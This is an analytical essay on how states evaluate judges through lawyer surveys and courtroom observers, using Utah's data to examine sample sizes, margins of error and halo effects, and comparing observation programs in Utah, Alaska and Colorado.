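Programs differ in how carefully they check that a respondent has met the judge. Alaska sends its survey to every active lawyer in the state, and to inactive and retired ones who live there. Idaho surveys lawyers who have appeared before the judge in the past twelve months. Hawaii relies on lawyers to say whether they have appeared. Kalil recommends surveying only people with recent, direct contact with the judge, and possibly giving more weight to those who have had more contact. Some judges complained to Kalil and colleagues that nobody verifies whether the writer of an anonymous comment has ever been in their courtroom.

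Verification conflicts with the anonymity that lawyers insist on because they will have to appear before the same judge again. Judges find anonymous criticism hard to interpret, and one compared it to "chasing ghosts". As a compromise, Kalil suggests asking lawyers whether they have appeared before the judge once or several times, rather than exactly how many times, and giving the judge only totals of the information about respondents. This should work in a large city, but in a rural district with six lawyers, even a description such as "mostly criminal cases" may identify someone.

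Utah's 1-to-5 response scale has labels only at its two ends, so one lawyer's 3 may be another's 4. Kalil prefers either a frequency scale, from "never" to "every time", or an agreement scale with several points over grades or a choice between "acceptable" and "unacceptable". The frequency scale suits behavior-based items better, because two lawyers who saw a judge interrupt witnesses at every hearing should choose the same answer, whatever they think of the judge. Agreement scales leave more room for the general "judginess" that Singer describes. But a frequency scale makes little sense for a litigant who has had one hearing, so a yes-or-no question would work better there.

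Respondents also need a way to say "I have no basis to judge". Utah law requires such an option for yes-or-no questions but does not mention one for the 1-to-5 scale. Without that option, a lawyer who has never seen the judge prepare a case must skip the statement about diligent work habits or guess from a general impression, and such guesses add to the halo effect. But the option also reduces the number of answers to each question, which matters when there are already few.

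Kalil suggests two more ways to make respondents think before they score. The form can mix favorable and unfavorable statements about the judge, so that anyone who ticks the same column throughout contradicts themselves. It can also ask respondents, before they score anything, to describe specific good and bad things they remember the judge doing. Kalil says this technique, called structured free recall, makes memories more accurate and complete and reduces bias.

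Free-text comments can tell a judge what to change, which a score of 3.6 cannot. They also attract abuse. One judge told Kalil and colleagues that specific comments are the most helpful, "but this is tempered by those with an axe to grind". In Utah, the commission's executive director must withhold any comment that the law would bar an employer from acting on. Kalil would also remove threats, personal attacks and comments that stem from anger about a ruling. She advises warning respondents of this, since states that do so get fewer such comments.

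Few people would object to removing threats, but to remove comments that stem from anger about a ruling, the reviewer has to guess the writer's motive. Someone who writes "she ruled against me before I had finished speaking" is angry about the result but has also reported a serious fault in procedure. It would be safer to keep any comment that describes what the judge did, even if the writer is angry.

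### What 29 answers can show

However good the form is, it tells a commission little if few people fill it in. The *Las Vegas Review-Journal*, a Nevada newspaper, runs its own survey of lawyers about local judges. In 2019 it invited about 5,200 lawyers and 674 answered, a response rate of about 13%. For one judge, only 29 lawyers gave ratings. (The newspaper's surveys have also shown gaps by judges' gender and race, which is a separate problem.)

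We learn little about that judge from the 13%. Many of the 5,200 had probably never appeared in the judge's courtroom and were right not to give a rating. We need to know what share of the lawyers with recent cases before this judge answered, and a survey sent to thousands of lawyers doesn't show that. If 40 lawyers had such cases, the 29 answers cover most of them, but if 400 did, 29 is a small sample.

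Suppose there were several hundred lawyers and the 29 are a random sample of them, which is the most favorable assumption. Suppose also that 18 of the 29, or 62%, want the judge to stay in office. The standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 29), or about 0.09, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 18 points. Support among all the lawyers could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 80%, so we can't conclude that most of them want to keep the judge. At least 21 of the 29 would have to favor keeping the judge to rule out an even split at the usual 5% level. Even with 47 lawyers, Utah's average per judge, the margin would be about 14 points.

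Scores on a five-point scale have the same problem. If individual answers have a standard deviation of one point, an average from 29 people has a margin of error of nearly 0.4 points. Two judges with 29 answers each would need to differ by about half a point to show with confidence that lawyers rate one above the other, so a newspaper ranking based on smaller gaps could largely reflect chance.

Still, 29 answers can reveal a glaring fault. If 27 of the 29 respondents say that the judge regularly starts court late, the judge almost certainly has a punctuality problem. Small surveys are therefore more useful for screening out bad judges than for comparing adequate ones.

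All of this assumes a random sample, but judges in several states told Kalil and colleagues that unhappy people are the most likely to respond. Suppose 400 lawyers have appeared before a judge and 300 of them approve of the judge. If 5% of those who approve respond, and 14% of those who disapprove, the survey gets 15 favorable answers and 14 unfavorable ones. Approval appears to be 52% when it is actually 75%. Doubling both response rates would double the number of answers but leave the result at 52%.

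A small group can also distort the score on purpose. One judge reported seeing lawyers conspire to submit similar comments so that another judge would get a "do not retain" recommendation. If 24 lawyers give a judge an average of 4.0 and five others agree to each give a 1, the average falls to about 3.5.

Some states set a minimum number of responses. Hawaii requires 18 before it summarizes a judge's survey results in a report, and Massachusetts requires 25 from lawyers before it evaluates a judge, according to IAALS. Both minimums are below 29, but both states keep individual results from the public, so a judge who scores low by chance has to discuss the result but does not lose votes over it.

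To get more responses, Kalil recommends shorter forms, text messages and reminders from people with authority. Utah has used a recorded message from its chief justice. But even motivated people may not respond. IAALS sent a survey to 1,793 judges, who had strong views about low response rates, and 37% completed it. In Massachusetts, 24 of 360 judges did.

Kalil also advises commissioners to weigh criticism against a judge's caseload, since five critical responses out of ten look different if the judge handled 1,000 cases that year. The caseload is a good reason not to treat ten responses as conclusive, but nobody knows what the other people in those cases thought, so commissioners cannot count them as satisfied.

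## Testing whether survey scores tell one virtue from another

Even if a commission gets enough responses about each judge, it still has to find out whether its category scores measure several qualities or one general opinion recorded several times. Gill and Oganesyan tested this on Utah's surveys from 2012 and 2014, using 6,881 responses about 71 judges that they obtained through a public-records request. Three quarters of the responses came from lawyers and the rest from court staff and jurors. Their paper is a conference draft labeled preliminary, and some of its numbers need to be read with care. The published version, *The Ideal Judge* (2016), also concludes that survey questions written for different qualities produce indistinguishable results.

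### Scores that rise and fall together

Gill and Oganesyan sorted Utah's questions into the ABA's five categories, so that each response gave a judge up to five scores. They calculated the correlation between each pair of scores. A correlation of 0 means that a respondent's score for a judge's legal ability doesn't help predict the same respondent's score for temperament, and a correlation of 1 means that it predicts the temperament score perfectly.

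| | Legal ability | Integrity and impartiality | Communication | Temperament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity and impartiality | 0.85 | | | |
| Communication | 0.88 | 0.81 | | |
| Temperament | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.83 | |
| Administrative capacity | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 |

Survey scores for legal ability and temperament correlate at 0.839, even though these should be among the easiest virtues to tell apart, since a judge can have either one without the other.

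Gill and Oganesyan also report Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that runs from 0 to 1 and rises when the answers to a set of questions move together. Survey designers want a high alpha within one category, because the answers to six questions about legal ability should move together. They want a lower alpha across the five categories, but Utah's was 0.967, so the five scores behave as if they all measured the same thing.

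The paper also concludes that questions within a category are no more alike than questions in different categories, because most correlations between two questions in the same category are lower than the correlations in the table above. This comparison is unfair because the table's correlations are between averages of several answers. Averaging reduces the effect of careless answers, so averages correlate more strongly than single answers do.

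The paper's figures allow a fairer comparison. The alphas for 2014 imply that two questions about legal ability correlate at about 0.86 on average, and two about temperament at about 0.77. If the 0.839 correlation holds for that year, a legal-ability question and a temperament question would correlate at about 0.71. Questions correlate somewhat more within a category than across categories, so respondents do distinguish legal ability from temperament a little.

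### How much of the overlap is measurement error?

Random error in two scores makes them look less related than they are. Psychologists correct for this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two scores' reliabilities. In 2014 alpha was 0.974 for legal ability and 0.943 for temperament, so the calculation is:

0.839 ÷ √(0.974 × 0.943) = 0.839 ÷ 0.958 ≈ 0.88

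The two scores share about 77% of their variation (the square of their 0.88 correlation). The other 23% is not shared, so the survey does not completely merge the two qualities.

The 0.839 combines both years, so the correction assumes that the 2014 alphas also hold for 2012. The paper's 2012 alpha for temperament, 0.985, must be a mistake. It covers three questions whose highest correlation with each other is 0.775, and the alpha for three such questions cannot exceed about 0.91.

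The correction also assumes that the errors in one score are unrelated to the errors in the other. A halo effect breaks this assumption, because a lawyer who resents a judge may mark down both legal ability and temperament. That shared error raises the observed correlation, and the correction does not remove it. The 0.88 is therefore a good estimate of the correlation between respondents' opinions of the two qualities, but it may be far too high for the correlation between the qualities themselves.

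Lawyers in Hawaii distinguished the two qualities more clearly. *Evaluation of the Judicial Performance Program* (Heim and Hirata, 1995) analyzed 311 questionnaires in which lawyers rated 12 judges in particular proceedings. Legal ability correlated at 0.87 with management skills but only at 0.63 with "comportment", which covers courtesy, patience, compassion and the absence of arrogance. The same correction raises the 0.63 to about 0.65, so legal ability and comportment scores share about 43% of their variation, compared with 77% in Utah.

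The difference may come from the forms. Hawaii asked about one proceeding and named the traits of temperament directly, while Utah's temperament questions included whether parties had a meaningful opportunity to be heard, which is partly a legal matter. Hawaii's lawyers could also mark a question "not applicable", and did so for 19% of the legal-ability answers. Nobody has tested which of these features mattered, and 12 judges is a small sample.

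### Do the scores separate one judge from another?

A survey might still distinguish between judges even if it cannot distinguish between virtues. A high alpha isn't enough to establish this, because it shows only that each lawyer answers consistently. If every lawyer had a firm opinion of a judge but no two lawyers agreed, alpha would be high, yet the judge's average would depend on which lawyers replied. Heim and Hirata found alphas of 0.94 to 0.97 for their three scales, but when they accounted for chance differences in which lawyers replied, the reliability of the judges' averages fell to between 0.79 and 0.87.

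Gill and Oganesyan did not calculate this second kind of reliability, but they report enough data to estimate it. Legal ability drew 4,354 answers about 71 judges, or roughly 60 each, where an answer is one respondent's average over the questions in the category. Individual answers had a standard deviation of 0.904 on the five-point scale, which gives a variance of 0.904², or 0.817. The variance due to chance in an average of 60 answers should be 0.817 ÷ 60, or about 0.014.

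The judges' averages in 2014 varied more than that. Their standard deviation was 0.248, which gives a variance of about 0.062. Chance accounts for 0.014 of the 0.062, and the reliability is the remaining share:

1 − (0.014 ÷ 0.062) ≈ 0.78

If Utah had surveyed a second group of 60 people about each judge, the two sets of averages would probably have correlated at nearly 0.8, which is respectable. For the 24 judges of 2012, whose averages were closer together, the same method gives about 0.66.

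The estimate assumes that every judge had about 60 answers, that respondents answered independently, and that they were a random sample of the people who knew the judge. If some judges had only 20 answers, the reliability of their scores would be much lower than 0.78.

When each judge has 60 answers instead of 29, the gap in scores needed to show a real difference between two judges falls from about half a point to about a third of a point. If the 2014 scores followed a bell curve, about half of the judges were in the middle of the range and within a third of a point of each other, so the survey cannot rank most of them against one another.

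### Why the models explain so little

Gill and Oganesyan also tried to predict the scores. Their statistical models included the judge's sex, law school, years on the bench and press coverage, along with facts about the respondent, such as whether he or she was a lawyer. The models explained between 2% and 6% of the variance, depending on the category. A guess at a respondent's rating based on all of these facts would be only slightly more accurate than guessing the overall average every time.

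The prestige of the judge's law school was unrelated to the scores. The paper treats this as worrying because it uses prestige as a stand-in for ability, but where someone studied decades ago is weak evidence of how well they run a courtroom. The statistical models included no direct measure of the judge's work, such as how fast cases moved or how often higher courts reversed the judge's rulings.

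In the reliability calculation, real differences among the judges accounted for about 6% of the variance in individual answers (about 0.048 out of 0.817). The rest was disagreement among people who rated the same judge. Even a perfect measure of each judge's legal ability could therefore have explained only about 6% of the variance, so a result of 2% does not mean that the ratings are worthless.

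Ratings in ordinary workplaces reflect differences between the people rated better than Utah's judicial surveys do. *Selection tests work better than we think they do*, a commentary on hiring research, cites a finding that 21% to 25% of the variance in job ratings comes from the person rated. That research used a different method from the Utah study, and supervisors see more of an employee than most lawyers see of a judge. Utah's judges had also passed merit selection, which probably removed many of the weakest candidates and left smaller differences to detect.

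### When the mix of respondents changes

The best predictor of a score was whether the respondent was a lawyer. With the other factors held constant, lawyers rated judges 0.7 points lower than lay respondents on legal ability, and 0.33 to 0.43 points lower on the other categories. A judge's average can therefore change with the proportion of lawyers among the respondents.

If lawyers rate a judge 4.0 for legal ability and lay respondents rate the same judge 4.7, the average is 4.35 when half of the respondents are lawyers and 4.175 when three quarters are. The score drops by 0.175 points even though neither the judge's conduct nor anyone's opinion has changed.

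That drop is about 70% of the standard deviation among judges in 2014. If the other judges' respondents stayed the same, it would move a judge from the middle of the ranking to roughly the bottom quarter. The calculation assumes that the gap between lawyers and lay people is the same for every judge and that the commission pools all the answers with equal weight.

Utah now lets only lawyers rate legal ability, so for that category this example is more a warning to other states than a description of Utah. Lay people must already have given few of the legal-ability ratings in 2012 and 2014. If they had given half, a gap of 0.7 points between them and lawyers would have explained about 15% of the variance on its own, but the whole model explained only 2%. In the other four categories, where lay answers were common, the same change in the mix would lower a score by about 0.1 points, or a third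 to a half of the standard deviation among judges. A commission can avoid the problem by publishing separate averages for lawyers and lay people or by giving each group a fixed weight.

### Halo, or virtues that go together?

Gill and Oganesyan attribute the overlap between categories to the halo effect. Another possible explanation is that good qualities really do occur together. A judge who reads the file the night before a hearing is more likely to apply the right rule, explain it clearly and start on time. She may also be more patient, because she is not trying to catch up while the lawyers talk.

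Research on other jobs gives some support to each explanation. Viswesvaran and Ones (2000), in *Perspectives on Models of Job Performance*, review decades of studies in which ratings of different parts of a job nearly always correlate positively. They argue that halo alone does not explain this, but concede that researchers disagree about what does. They also describe the contrary view of the psychologist John Campbell. He divided job performance into eight parts and held that the true correlations between them are small enough to treat the parts as distinct.

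Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones (2005), in *Is there a general factor in ratings of job performance?*, tried to measure both effects using 90 years of studies. Halo inflated the correlations between rated qualities by 33% when supervisors did the rating and by 63% when colleagues did. After the researchers removed halo and three other kinds of error, a general factor still accounted for 60% of the variance, so people who were good at one part of the job did tend to be good at the others.

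If halo inflated Utah's corrected correlation of 0.88 in the same proportion as it did for supervisors' or colleagues' ratings, the true correlation between legal ability and temperament would be about 0.66 or 0.54, respectively. These figures are only illustrative, because the lawyers who rate judges are neither their supervisors nor their colleagues. A correlation in that range would mean that the two virtues are related but that many judges have more of one than the other.

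Utah's data are stronger evidence that the correlations come from the raters. The correlations are calculated from individual responses, and nearly all of the variation in those responses is disagreement about the same judge. Scores for legal ability and temperament rise together mainly because some lawyers think better of a judge in both respects than other lawyers do. Given the spread of the judges' average scores, differences among judges would produce only about a tenth of the covariance between the two scores, even if the judges who were best on law were always best on temperament.

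So the high correlations in this survey cannot come mainly from virtues that go together in judges, though such virtues may still exist. Halo can produce the pattern, but so can leniency, where a lawyer gives every judge high marks. Two lawyers may also have seen the same judge on different days, one when she was rested and prepared and the other when she was neither. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know which judges each lawyer rated and what happened in their cases.

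Some of Gill and Oganesyan's evidence for halo is evidence of leniency instead. Respondents picked each of the survey's positive adjectives between 21% and 43% of the time and each negative one between 1% and 5% of the time. That shows that people are generous or that Utah has good judges, but a generous rater can still rank a judge's patience above her knowledge.

The one judge in the data with a scandal in the press, over his debts and a land dispute, provides more suggestive evidence. His scores were lower than the statistical models would otherwise predict, by 0.32 points on legal ability and 0.31 on administrative capacity but only 0.23 on integrity. News about a judge's finances should not make people doubt his legal ability, so this looks like a halo effect. But this is only one judge, and he may have been worse at the job before the scandal.

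Hawaii's results are mixed. Lawyers who had lost a trial rated the judge lower than winners did on both legal ability (3.7 against 4.2) and comportment (4.0 against 4.4), as we would expect if the verdict had a halo effect. Because there were just 53 such responses, only the difference in legal ability was statistically significant. But lawyers in criminal cases rated judges higher than lawyers in civil cases did on legal ability (4.2 against 3.9) and lower on comportment (4.1 against 4.4). If both scores reflected a single general opinion of the judge, they would have differed in the same direction.

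### Evidence that could settle it

Utah could learn more from the data it already has. For each judge, it could split the respondents at random, take the legal-ability score from one half and the temperament score from the other, and correlate the two across all 71 judges. Because the scores would come from different lawyers, one lawyer's overall impression of a judge could not affect both. If the correlation stayed high, either the virtues go together or lawyers in both halves were influenced by the judge's reputation. The estimate would be rough, since with 71 judges a correlation of 0.6 could reflect a true value from about 0.4 to 0.7.

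When raters may be relying on a shared reputation, their scores need to be checked against an outside fact. Cannon and Cipriani (2021), in *Quantifying halo effects in students' evaluation of teaching*, point out that a correlation between answers cannot show halo by itself, since the things students rate may really be related. They therefore compared students' ratings of the lecture room's capacity with its actual size, which does not depend on the lecturer's popularity.

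In *How reliable are Student Evaluations of Teaching?*, a University of Bristol summary of that work for general readers, Cannon and Cipriani conclude that students' answers track the independent information closely despite a possible halo effect. They warn that this does not justify comparing different teachers rated by different students. A ranking of judges would make the same kind of comparison. After a critic objected to their analysis, they rechecked the data and still concluded that halo need not make ratings uninformative (Cannon and Cipriani, 2024). But they also found that halo mattered more on one of their two campuses than on the other, so a result from one state's courts might not hold in another's.

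For judges, the obvious outside fact is when court starts, because Utah's survey asks about delay and a clerk could log the time. If lawyers who find a judge rude also call her late when the log shows she was punctual, that would be direct evidence of halo. The test would be even better if the form also asked about something beyond the judge's control, such as the heating in the courtroom. *Evidence of halo effects in student evaluations of communication instruction* (2002) describes a student survey with two irrelevant questions of this kind. Students' answers to these were somewhat more strongly linked to their ratings of teaching when the questions came at the end, after students had already given their opinion of the teacher.

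An experiment would be an even cleaner test. For *Investigating Halo and Ceiling Effects in Student Evaluations of Instruction*, researchers filmed a lecture, made specific behaviors of the teacher good or bad, and had 537 students at three universities rate it. A court research office could film an actor as a judge who gives the same ruling for the same reasons, patiently in one version and curtly in the other. If lawyers who watched the curt version gave lower scores for legal ability, the judge's manner would be affecting those scores. A commission could run the experiment once and apply the results to every later survey.

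Better questions may reduce the problem as well as detect it. In *A Behavior Based Evaluation Instrument for Judges*, Bernick and Pratto (1995) collected real incidents of judicial behavior and used them as benchmarks on the rating scales, with five items for each of six dimensions. They reported no halo and no leniency in a field test. But they were judging their own form, and Utah did not have the same success with its 2014 statements, many of which also described behavior.

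### Flagging a poor judge without profiling one

The scores are good enough to flag a possible problem with a judge. In 2014 the average judge scored 4.27 for legal ability and the lowest-scoring judge scored 3.47. With 60 responses, a judge's average has a standard error of about 0.12, so the 0.8-point gap is nearly seven standard errors. With only 20 responses, it would still be about four. Chance differences in which lawyers responded would not produce a gap that large, although a group of hostile lawyers could.

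Halo does less harm when a survey is used to flag poor judges. If lawyers mark a judge down on everything because she humiliates them, the commission still learns that something is wrong. It may not learn what, because the low score for legal ability could be a result of the humiliation. Gill and Oganesyan themselves say the exercise "may not be in vain" if its role is to warn of particularly low performers, and they suggest looking to written comments and courtroom observers for detail. Utah had few such warnings in those years, since the commission recommended all 71 judges for retention and only 8% of respondents thought the judge they rated should go.

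The scores can't support a profile of a judge's strengths and weaknesses. Suppose a judge gets 4.0 for legal ability and 4.3 for temperament, and her report to voters describes her as better with people than with the law. The average judge in 2014 had almost the same gap, 4.27 against 4.53, so that description fits judges in general. About a third of the average gap probably comes from the lay respondents, who score generously and who rated temperament but hardly ever legal ability.

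Equal scores for legal ability and temperament are weak evidence that a judge is equally good at both, because the halo effect could make a charming judge who is weak on the law look balanced. If a judge scored a full point lower on legal ability than on temperament, the gap would be unusual enough to investigate. The commission could randomly split her respondents into two halves and check whether the gap appeared in both. If it did, the commission would have good reason to read her decisions before telling voters anything about her knowledge of the law.

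## Watching judges in court

A survey answer combines what a lawyer saw with what the lawyer already thinks of the judge. Utah's commission also sends volunteers with no case before the judge to sit in the courtroom and record what happens. When the legislature created the commission in 2008, it included courtroom observation in the short list of evidence the commission may consider. The commission tested observation on ten judges and adopted formal rules in October 2010. Observers look only at procedural fairness.

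The fullest early account of the program is Leben (2011), *Considering Procedural-Fairness Concepts in the Courts of Utah*. Steve Leben, then a Kansas appeals judge, had co-written a well-known paper urging courts to adopt procedural fairness, and Utah's observation form opens with a passage from that paper. He is therefore sympathetic to the program, but he reprints the forms, so readers can check much of what he says.

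### How Utah recruits and sends observers

The commission advertises for volunteers, takes written applications and interviews candidates, looking for people with a wide range of life experience. Under the rule in the Utah Judicial Performance Evaluation Commission's *DAR File No. 42186* (2017), it turns away anyone who works with the courts, is closely related to a judge, has a lawsuit pending in the state's courts, or seems too biased to be objective. The 2017 notice proposed lifting a ban on people with felony convictions. This was sensible for a program about how courts treat people, because a former defendant knows how a hearing feels from the defendant's side.

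New observers take classes on each level of court. They then watch hearings as a group and discuss what they saw, where they can learn that two people may take the same remark differently. They also practice using the form and learn the confidentiality rules, which forbid them to tell anyone outside the program what they wrote. This leaves them little chance to influence one another.

The commission evaluates each judge around the middle of the term and again before the retention election. In each cycle, at least four observers each watch the judge for at least two hours while court is in session, in one sitting or over several visits. The commission tells judges at the start of the cycle that observers will come and shows them the form, but the observers do not announce themselves.

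In *Looking into Utah's judicial courtrooms*, Slama (2022) describes the work of Becky Overacker, a volunteer who had worked in chemistry before she retired. Over four years, Overacker traveled to courts all over the state and wrote about 120 reports, each two or three pages long. In court she took notes throughout, tried to get the judge's exact words, and carried a letter from the commission in case anyone asked who she was. By 2022 the program had used 293 volunteers.

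JPEC reports that it collected 221 observations for its 2022 evaluations of 72 judges. The average was about three per judge, fewer than the four set by the rule, probably because some part-time judges in the lowest courts get a shorter evaluation.

### What observers write down

The Utah Judicial Performance Evaluation Commission's *Courtroom Observation Report* (2016) has three main headings: neutrality, respect and voice. Each has a short explanation, a list of sample behaviors and one open question. Observers describe what the judge did and, separately, how they reacted to it. According to the instructions, they should not expect to see every sample behavior on every visit.

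The four sample behaviors for voice are that the judge

- let the participants put forward their points of view and arguments;
- showed the parties that the judge had heard their story or point of view;
- acted in a way that showed full consideration of the case, as the witnesses, arguments and documents had presented it;
- paid attention, where appropriate, to whether the participants understood what was going on.

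A judge can do one of these without the others. If a tenant talks for five minutes and the judge then rules without mentioning anything the tenant said, the tenant has had a chance to speak but no sign that the judge listened. An observer can easily see this. It is harder to tell whether the judge fully considered the case, because the observer has not read the documents and can report only whether the judge seemed to have read them.

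Neutrality has eight sample behaviors, including keeping a neutral expression, explaining how the rules apply, being "unhurried, patient and careful", and applying the rules consistently across people and cases. Utah's survey statements left out patience, so observers help fill that gap. An observer may see a judge deal with twenty defendants in a row during two hours of short criminal hearings, but would learn much less about consistency from two hours of one trial. The form has a space for the type of proceeding, which helps the commission tell these visits apart.

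Respect has the longest list, with ten behaviors. They include using clear language, helping people understand what they must do next, and showing respect through eye contact, posture and tone of voice.

At the end, observers say whether they would be confident of fair treatment if they had to appear before this judge, and why. Earlier versions asked whether they would feel comfortable. The new wording is better because few people feel comfortable in court, even before an excellent judge.

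A consultant then reads all the reports on a judge and sorts the comments into common themes, minority views and anomalies. When Leben was writing, the consultant was an education professor who specialized in this kind of analysis. Only the consultant's summary goes into the public report on the judge. Another analyst might find different themes in the same comments. The commission could check this with little extra work by having two people sort some of the reports separately.

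### Why Utah dropped the scores

The 2010 form had four headings, and observers scored the judge on each from 1 ("inadequate") to 5 ("outstanding") and wrote comments. From autumn 2011 they wrote only comments. Leben thought dropping the scores probably lost nothing useful, because ratings from five or fewer observers "would be of little statistical significance".

Suppose that five observers rate a judge 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5 for respect. The average is 4.2 and the standard deviation is 0.84, so the standard error of the average is:

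0.84 ÷ √5 ≈ 0.37

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 standard errors for a large sample but 2.78 for five ratings, because such a small sample gives only a rough estimate of how much observers' ratings vary. The margin here is about one point either way, so the judge's true average could be anywhere from 3.2, just above "acceptable", to the top of the scale.

Differences between judges are much smaller than that. In Utah's 2014 survey, judges' average scores for legal ability had a standard deviation of about 0.25 points. If judges differ by a similar amount in how respectfully they treat people, five ratings are too few to tell most of them apart. To cut the margin to a quarter of a point, the commission would need more than 40 observers for each judge, or about 3,000 visits for a group of 72.

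Like small surveys, the scores could still have flagged a very bad judge, since all five observers would have been unlikely to give a 1 by chance.

Written comments come from the same few visits, so they are no more representative of the judge's work, but they can record specific incidents. If an observer writes that the judge signed papers while a defendant was speaking, it happened, whatever the other observers saw on other days. Comments also help explain why observers disagree. When one observer gives a 3 and another a 5, the commission cannot tell from the scores whether they saw different behavior or use the scale differently, but it usually can from a description of each visit. However, voters cannot easily compare two judges by reading paragraphs of comments.

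The 2011 form also dropped the trustworthiness heading and moved most of its sample behaviors under neutrality or respect. It omitted two behaviors that an observer in the public seats can hardly see, that the judge was sincere about the basis for his or her actions and that the judge avoided impropriety. The commission also changed "was prepared for the proceedings" to "seemed prepared", which more accurately describes what an observer can know.

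Counts of specific behaviors can mislead, even if they avoid asking observers for opinions. Leben wanted states to observe appellate judges too, and he thought observers could see whether a judge takes up most of a lawyer's time or gives the lawyer a chance to answer. But he opposed counting a judge's questions, because he thought some judges learn better from reading than from discussion. Justice Clarence Thomas of the US Supreme Court had not asked a question for more than five years at the time. Utah's Judicial Performance Evaluation Commission was still discussing the pros and cons of observing appellate judges in August 2026, according to its *Meeting Minutes* (2026).

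### From comments to a pass or a fail

Utah turns this written evidence into a yes-or-no finding. The 2017 version of the commission's rule requires a judge to show "by a preponderance of the evidence" that his or her conduct in court promotes procedural fairness. This is the ordinary standard in American civil cases and means "more likely than not." The evidence consists of the courtroom observations and the relevant survey answers.

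Voters see the result next to the survey scores. The Utah Judicial Performance Evaluation Commission's *Statewide Retention Judge Overview* (2020) lists one juvenile court judge with 4.6 for legal ability, 4.8 for integrity and temperament, 4.8 for administrative skills and "Pass" for procedural fairness. Procedural fairness is one of the minimum standards the commission considers when it votes on a judge.

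The rule gives no formula for combining the two kinds of evidence. If lawyers rate a judge highly for respect but three of four observers write that he read his email during testimony, the commissioners have to decide which to believe. The observers arguably deserve more weight here, since they were watching for this behavior and had nothing at stake. But the pass mark does not show the disagreement. A judge whom every observer admired gets the same mark as one who only just satisfied the commission, and a voter has to read the summary of comments to tell them apart.

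The Utah Legislature has kept observation among the permitted kinds of evidence through several revisions of the state's law, including the 2026 amendments. Schreifels lists observers' feedback among the information that voters could consult that year.

### Alaska's scores and Colorado's visits

In 2011 only two other states, Alaska and Colorado, used courtroom observation in an official statewide evaluation of trial judges. They made different choices about who should watch and what to record.

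Alaska Judicial Observers, a separate organization, reports to the state's Judicial Council every two years. Its observers score judges from 1 ("poor") to 5 ("excellent") in ten areas, including whether the judge paid attention, could be understood, explained the proceedings and treated everyone professionally. How much these scores mean depends on how many observers rate each judge, for the same reasons that led Utah to stop using such scores.

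Alaska's observers score the judge's consideration for the plaintiff or victim separately from consideration for the defendant, a distinction missing from Utah's old scores. A generous observer will probably score both too high and a harsh one both too low, but this should have less effect on the gap between the two scores. A steady gap in favor of victims over many visits would be a reason to look more closely at the judge's neutrality. It would not prove bias, because defendants may behave worse in court than victims do.

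Colorado sends its commissioners to watch judges in court. Under the rules in force in 2011, every member of a local commission had to make unannounced visits to the courtrooms of at least three of the judges under evaluation, and the commission had to make sure that each judge received "adequate observation". A commission of ten members would therefore make at least 30 visits, or an average of two per judge if it were evaluating 15 judges. Colorado Politics reports that commissioners still observe judges and also speak with them.

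Colorado's commissioners benefit from seeing the judge at work before they write the finding, instead of depending on someone else's summary. Four of the ten members are lawyers, who can follow legal arguments that would lose most volunteers. But a commissioner who has just read a survey comment calling the judge impatient will probably look for impatience and find it, so the visit adds less than it seems to. Local commissions could also organize their visits differently, so judges in Denver and on the eastern plains might not face the same test. Utah's volunteers all use the same form and have no vote on the judge, which makes their reports easier to compare and more independent of the survey.

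### What a lay observer notices

Lawyers give more weight to outcomes than the public does, so Leben considered trained lay observers essential to evaluating a trial judge. His best example comes from a video that he and a Minnesota judge, Kevin Burke, used for training. In it, an experienced and well-regarded New Hampshire judge heard arguments about whether to lift an order that kept a defendant in a domestic-violence case away from the woman he had lived with. The man was the family's main earner, but he had no car and had relied on her to drive him to work, so the family's income had stopped.

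For most of the argument the judge was signing a stack of routine papers. When the woman's turn came, she began to say that the defendant "never really hit me that night", and the prosecutor objected. She moved on before the judge had looked up, in effect ruling on the objection herself.

The lawyers in that case might never have mentioned this in a survey. Judges commonly sign orders on the bench, and Leben admits that he did it himself without thinking about how it looked. The judge may have made the right decision about the order. But the woman and anyone else in the room could see that he was not giving her his full attention.

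This judge was one of six in New Hampshire who each agreed to be filmed for about half a day. They watched their recordings and wrote down what they had not noticed before and what they could improve. One had read paperwork while defendants were speaking about their bail conditions and called it "pretty rude". Another tended to look angry. A third believed he or she was patient, but saw that the pressure of dozens of files came across as impatience.

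Some of the comments concern neutrality. One judge noticed being warmer toward lawyers the judge knew and respected, and thought this a particular problem when the other side had no lawyer. Another always questioned the lawyer before the person without one, because the lawyer usually understood the issues better. A lawyer who benefits from this treatment is unlikely to report it in a survey, and the person without a lawyer may not know that the judge treats anyone differently.

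The judges also found their own behavior hard to interpret. One nodded often and could not tell whether people would take this as listening or agreement. That is a good reason for Utah to collect the observer's reaction as well as the behavior, since an observer can at least say how the nodding looked from the public seats. Another judge pointed out that the filming took place on an unusually quiet day, when every case got more time than normal. An observer who came that day would have reported a more relaxed courtroom than usual.

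Leben thought the answers were probably typical of what most judges would learn. Six volunteers are too few to support that, and judges who agree to let other judges watch their recordings may be more open to criticism than most. He doesn't report whether any of the six changed. Still, the exercise is cheap, and it helps with a problem that surveys handle badly, because a judge who thinks she is patient may dismiss a low score but will find it harder to dismiss a recording.

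### What observers miss

Courtroom observers can't see much of a judge's work, such as reading files, writing decisions and sometimes talking with lawyers in chambers (the judge's private office). They learn about this work only indirectly, for instance when a judge seems unfamiliar with the case at the start of a hearing.

Observers also cannot tell whether a ruling was legally correct, and Utah does not ask them to, but their view of the rulings can affect what they write. Overacker once reported that one judge worried her because he was so favorable to the prosecution that "everything they asked for, they got". Her concern may have been justified, but the prosecutors may also have made only reasonable requests that morning, and a person without legal training would have trouble telling the difference. A few years later the commission sent her back to the same judge, and she found him much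 more open. Her report may have helped, since the commission shares observers' findings with judges, but she could also have seen him on two different kinds of day, as both visits were short.

Four visits by observers will usually reveal a judge's habits but miss occasional outbursts. Suppose that a judge humiliates someone in one out of every 20 two-hour sessions, and that four observers each attend a different session. The chance that at least one of them sees it happen is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, and the chance that at least two do is about 1%. If the judge does it in half of all sessions, the chances are 94% and 69%. When an observer does see a rare outburst, theirs will almost certainly be the only such report, and the consultant may well class it as an anomaly. Commissioners should keep this in mind when they read the anomalies, because one credible report of a judge screaming at a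 witness matters more than three reports of pleasant sessions.

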